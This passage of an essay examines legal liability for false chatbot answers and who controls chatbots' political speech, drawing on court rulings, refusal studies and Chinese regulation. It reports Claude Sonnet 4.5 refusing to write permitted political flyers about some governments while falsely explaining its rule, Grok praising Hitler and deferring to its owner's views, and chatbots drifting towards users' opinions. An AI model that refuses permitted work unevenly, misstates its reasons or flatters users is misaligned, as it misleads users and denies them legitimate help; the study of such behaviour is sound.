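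Tone also argues that developers can't foresee what millions of users will do with a chatbot's answers. That is a good defence if someone uses general chemistry to build a bomb, but a poor one for medicine, where the danger is easy to foresee. For example, Anthropic already tells Claude not to state a child's drug dose from memory.

At least one judge has been willing to treat a chatbot as a possible product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let a claim that Character.AI's model was defective go forward in a suicide case, according to *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by the Tech Justice Law Project, which is on the family's side. But the case was about a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable teenager, not wrong information, and the judge decided only that the family could continue its suit.

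Winters has sued in a California state court, which does not have to follow the mushroom ruling because a federal court made it. He must still prove that he would have gone to a doctor if ChatGPT had answered differently, and that earlier treatment would have helped. A claim that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care seems more promising than one that it is liable for any wrong answer. It would also be less likely to make companies stop their chatbots from discussing useful subjects, as Tone fears, because a company that took reasonable care could still let its chatbot answer.

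### How much a warning helps the company

AI companies usually warn users that answers may be wrong, but the legal value of these warnings varies. They helped OpenAI a great deal in *Walters*, both as a reason Riehl should not have believed the accusation and as evidence that the company had been careful. They also helped the Chinese provider show it was not at fault. Goldman observes that if such warnings were always enough, defamation suits over chatbots would be pointless.

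*Walters* does not go that far. Riehl had several other reasons to doubt the summary and in the end did not believe it. Tedone adds that the argument will weaken as chatbots improve and people come to trust them despite the warnings. In Starbuck's case, Adams would not consider Google's warnings yet because there was no evidence of what the warnings said or whether readers of the false statements had seen them.

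The Munich court was less lenient with Google. It found that users' ability to check the links did not excuse Google, because an overview reads like a complete answer and displays no visible warning that it may be unreliable. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google continued to argue after the ruling that people can "dig deeper and verify".

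In May 2024, the European data protection authorities' task force on ChatGPT concluded that telling users about possible errors is useful but does not satisfy the rule that personal data be accurate.

These decisions differ partly because the laws set different tests. A warning matters if a court has to decide what a reader believed or whether a company was careful, but much less if the only question is whether a statement about someone is false. It is also fairer to count a warning against the user who saw it than against the person the chatbot accused, who never agreed to anything.

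### Which errors have a claimant

A company is least able to blame the technology when it uses a chatbot to deal with its own customers. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada in February 2024 and called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission". The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another.

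Moffatt won because he had relied on a statement by the company selling to him and could show exactly how much it had cost him. Few people harmed by other errors have as strong a case.

| Type of error | Who can bring a claim | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about a named person | The person, under defamation law and, in the EU, data protection law | US law requires fault, and the victim may never see the answer |
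| Dangerous advice | The injured user, probably for negligence | US courts have protected publishers, and the user must prove that the advice caused the injury |
| Company misdescribing its own policy | The customer who relied on it | The sum is often too small to be worth a lawsuit |
| False claim about history or public affairs | Usually nobody | No particular person has lost anything a court can measure |

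The last kind of error can still lead to a lawsuit if it harms an identifiable group or company. Campact could sue because Grok named it. If Grok had said that taxpayers fund most political campaigning in Germany, it might have misled voters just as badly, but no single organisation would have had a claim.

Some governments prosecute particular falsehoods. Repeating the claims of Holocaust deniers can be a crime in France, and in November 2025 prosecutors in Paris began to examine posts in which Grok had done so. Consumer protection agencies can also act if a company has deceived customers about how its chatbot works. Neither power covers a chatbot's false account of why a war began, unless the account breaks one of the few laws on historical denial or the company has made promises about such answers.

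The gap that Wachter and colleagues describe is therefore real, but it covers only some false answers. Courts could deal with most false accusations and broken promises by adapting existing law, and may yet do the same for dangerous advice. They can't easily do so for errors about history or public affairs, because normally someone who has suffered a loss must bring the case. To cover those errors, a legislature would have to let a regulator or a consumer group act even when no one has suffered a loss.

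## Who gains control over public discussion

A regulator that could act on false chatbot answers about history or public affairs would influence what millions of people read on these subjects. Companies already have this influence, and some governments have it over chatbots they do not regulate. A new duty would shift existing influence, so it matters how governments and companies use it now.

### Speech restrictions that cross borders

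In March 2026, the Oversight Board, a body of 20 experts that reviews what Meta allows on its social networks, tested whether the models behind popular chatbots would criticise governments. Its paper, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), covers 10 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The researchers picked five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). They chose four targets in each, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and made seven requests about every target:

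- a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticising the target
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it and whether there were good reasons to protest against it
- an argument justifying violence against the target, and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

They sent each request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, and collected 13,524 answers.

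On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and critical limericks about the restrictive places, but only 14% about the others. For China the rate was 45%. The type of country made almost no difference to how often models refused to give opinions (41% for both groups) or to write about violence (94% and 92%). Some models treated both groups of countries alike, while others differed greatly:

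| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused to write one against Turkey's president, it wrote that the rule applied "to any political figure, regardless of country". The flyers against Trump show that it did not follow this rule, so a user who believed the explanation would have been misled.

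The Board worries that protesters in Brisbane could get less help criticising China or Saudi Arabia, which Australian law allows. The test does not quite show this, because each request for a flyer said the protest was in the target's own country. A model could reasonably infer, for example, that the user would hand out a flyer about Thailand's king in Bangkok, where insulting him can lead to years in prison. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which is consistent with refusals based on the risk to the user. But a model could address that risk by writing the flyer and adding a warning.

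Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Local law therefore does not explain the results for Taiwan. The Board could not determine the cause of any of these differences, and it tested the models without the instructions that companies add to their chatbots.

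*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Board's data with the FTC's proposal on hidden steering, in which all but one of the examples are hypothetical. The proposal would cover these refusals only if a company had deliberately chosen to follow foreign speech laws without telling users.

Governments can also influence foreign chatbots through the text used to train them. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this influence in six studies, five of them about China. It found that 1.64% of documents in a large public collection of Chinese web text shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

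The researchers then trained an open model further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, almost 80% of the time its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, and found that commercial chatbots described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That comparison shows only a correlation, but the training experiment makes it more convincing that training text explains the pattern.

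ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report on both studies, gives an example. ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said the answer depends on how you define democracy. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots this way, but some may try now that the method is public.

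### China's duty of accuracy

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have required companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China to make AI-generated content more accurate. The same article also requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, and companies must explain their training data sources and labelling rules to inspectors who ask.

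The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025, calls for answers that better match "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That may be a sensible test for a medicine dose, but mainstream perception of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a subject China has censored for decades, depends heavily on what the state has let people read.

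The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. The recommended tests use a bank of at least 2,000 questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords. Companies must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", which could exclude an independent news site entirely.

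The tests include questions that a model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't comply by making its model refuse every political question. The model has to discuss these subjects in terms that the authorities accept.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released in 2023 or 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American ones refused less than 3%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Despite China's duty of accuracy, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner and one of the government's best-known critics, as a Japanese scientist.

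The difference in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain the gap. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove the rules caused the difference.

The effects can extend to answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, describes a test of four newer Chinese models on 40 topics in 37 places. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon turned to praising the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, content about China substantially displaced the actual subject in 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin ones.

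Those percentages are rough, because the researcher used Claude to score the answers and asked each question only once in each language. The researcher also accessed the models through an outside service whose providers may add their own instructions.

CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, also found that answers varied by language. An earlier Kimi model agreed with about 26% of a set of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. The US government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but independent researchers have found similar patterns.

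China's rules include several measures that people in democracies also propose, including a duty of accuracy, regular testing and disclosure to officials. In China these measures serve censorship because the government decides what is accurate about itself, and no independent court or free press can challenge it. Anyone drafting a similar law elsewhere should therefore ask who could overrule the regulator.

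### Missouri's letters about President Trump

American officials have put pressure on AI companies without an AI-specific law. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots reportedly ranked Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) called the question "seemingly simple". In a press release, the Missouri Attorney General said the companies' activities fell within his authority "to protect consumers from fraud and false advertising".

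According to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, he called ChatGPT's ranking objectively wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. These facts are relevant, but no list of facts produces a single correct ranking, because someone has to decide how much weight to give a president's foreign policy relative to, for example, his remarks about American Jews.

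Bailey did not sue. FIRE believes the threat put considerable pressure on OpenAI, but does not identify any answer that changed. FIRE also notes that Bailey had represented Missouri in a case accusing the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor their AI products. Jordan suspected the companies of suppressing too much, while another Republican thought they had not corrected enough.

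A vague ban on misleading answers gives officials like Bailey many grounds for action. He objected to the ranking itself, so a rule limited to broken promises would have given him far fewer.

FIRE also wants federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about content moderation, and wants states to adopt similar rules. Disclosure would have added little in Missouri, where Bailey published the letters himself. It would be more useful for private calls and meetings, where officials can make the same threats without the public knowing.

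### What changed inside Grok

Grok shows how much a company and its owner can influence political answers. It belongs to Elon Musk's xAI and replies publicly on Musk's social network, X, so users notice some changes within hours. When users found the February 2025 instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump, an xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

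After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May, xAI promised to review all changes to Grok's prompts, set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock and publish the prompts on GitHub. Outsiders could then see many later changes, but publishing the prompts did not prevent the worst incident.

When Grok praised Adolf Hitler on 8 July, its prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims, but in its apology xAI blamed other instructions in outdated code. Those instructions were to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. xAI quoted some of the instructions and said it had removed the code.

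In the same week, xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed it searching for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the war in Gaza. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI explained that Grok, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it should find out what Musk or the company thought. xAI then told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of either. An owner's views can therefore influence a chatbot's answers without anyone ordering it. Users found out in this case only because Grok displayed its searches.

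### Refusing questions and choosing sources

Companies also influence elections by deciding which questions their chatbots will not answer. Damião and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Copilot were more cautious than search engines before the 2024 elections. In the United States, the chatbots rarely named a politician or party, but they always answered when asked which issues voters should care about.

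The answers avoided candidates but still were not neutral. Issues that matter much more to Republicans appeared almost twice as often as those that matter much more to Democrats. The American sample had only 77 answers, but it shows that a chatbot can affect a campaign through the issues it chooses, even if it never mentions a candidate.

Companies still differ widely in how their chatbots handle political opinions. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the models most reluctant to say whether a leader deserved support, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost always answered. A chatbot protects people's independence by refusing to tell them how to vote, but voters may turn to a worse source if it also refuses to explain where the parties stand.

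When chatbots do answer, they tend to favour sources that are free and easy to find, as the Ballot Brief's success with Copilot showed. Waight and colleagues point out that governments give their material away while many high-quality publishers restrict access to theirs. A newspaper that blocks AI companies to protect its income may therefore lose influence over chatbots' answers.

Blocking state media sites would not solve this problem. Only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state material came from a known government or news site, because other sites had copied the text. Counting citations alone can't show which outlets chatbots leave out, so a fair test would compare their citations with a list of relevant sources that independent experts had drawn up in advance.

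### Who could capture the remedies

An independent standards body or a public panel would set common rules for the answers many users get, while competition and user choice would let those answers differ. Common rules work best for facts, such as voting deadlines. Differences are more acceptable on questions of value, where a single official answer would give whoever wrote it great power over public discussion.

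An independent standards body could test chatbots and publish its findings without giving a minister control over the answers. The Oversight Board offers a partial model. Meta funds it through a trust that the company does not control, and the Board has published unflattering results for Meta's Llama. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says Meta has responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations. But Meta does not have to adopt the recommendations, only respond to them, and the Board has no similar authority over other AI companies.

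The companies could capture such a body by funding it or supplying most of its experts, and a government could do so by appointing loyalists. The organisations that drafted China's standard include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. They brought technical knowledge, but the government's critics had no role.

If the body is working, it should sometimes rule against both its funders and the government of the day, and outside testers should find that chatbots give better answers after it intervenes. A smaller gap in how often chatbots refuse to criticise different governments would not be enough, because a company could achieve this by refusing to criticise any government.

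**Public participation** would let people outside the companies help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a small model on the results. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own rules, so the public changed much of the list.

The organisers still chose the participants, removed some statements and turned the rest into instructions. Whoever does this work can change the result. Organised campaigners could also flood an open vote. Choosing participants at random would make this harder, but it would not stop a majority from imposing its views on a minority.

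To show that participation works, a company should publish what the public asked for and explain any request it rejects. Outside testers should then be able to detect the accepted changes in the chatbot's answers, and people who lost a vote should still consider the process fair.

Competition among chatbots that openly differ already helps users get around some refusals. Someone who can't get a protest flyer from Claude could try Grok. Competition helps much less when several models have learned the same bias from the same text, and Waight and colleagues found the pro-government pattern in both ChatGPT and Claude.

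A few companies could dominate the market if they control the phones, search engines and social networks through which people reach chatbots. A rich owner could also run a popular chatbot at a loss to gain political influence. Brown, writing about social media, suggests limiting companies' size or using public grants to create varied forums, without letting the state choose their algorithms. The same approach could support rival chatbots, provided officials did not favour grant applicants who agreed with them.

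The number of brands is a poor measure of competition, because many products may use the same model and share its refusals. Better signs would be that several independently trained models have many users, that users know which way their own chatbot leans, and that almost any lawful political request gets a useful answer from at least one major chatbot.

**User choice of perspective** would offer variety within one chatbot. A user could ask for a trade unionist's account of a tax proposal, then a libertarian's. People wouldn't have to find and learn a new product, but the company would still write the list of perspectives and choose the default, which many people would probably never change. A government that disliked a perspective could order the company to remove it. Users could also choose only views they already hold, which would add to chatbots' existing tendency to drift towards the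 user's opinions.

To test such a feature, researchers could ask trade unionists and libertarians whether the chatbot had described their own views fairly. They could also ask the chatbot the same 200 factual questions under every setting. It should give the same tax rate from each perspective, even if its arguments about the tax differ.
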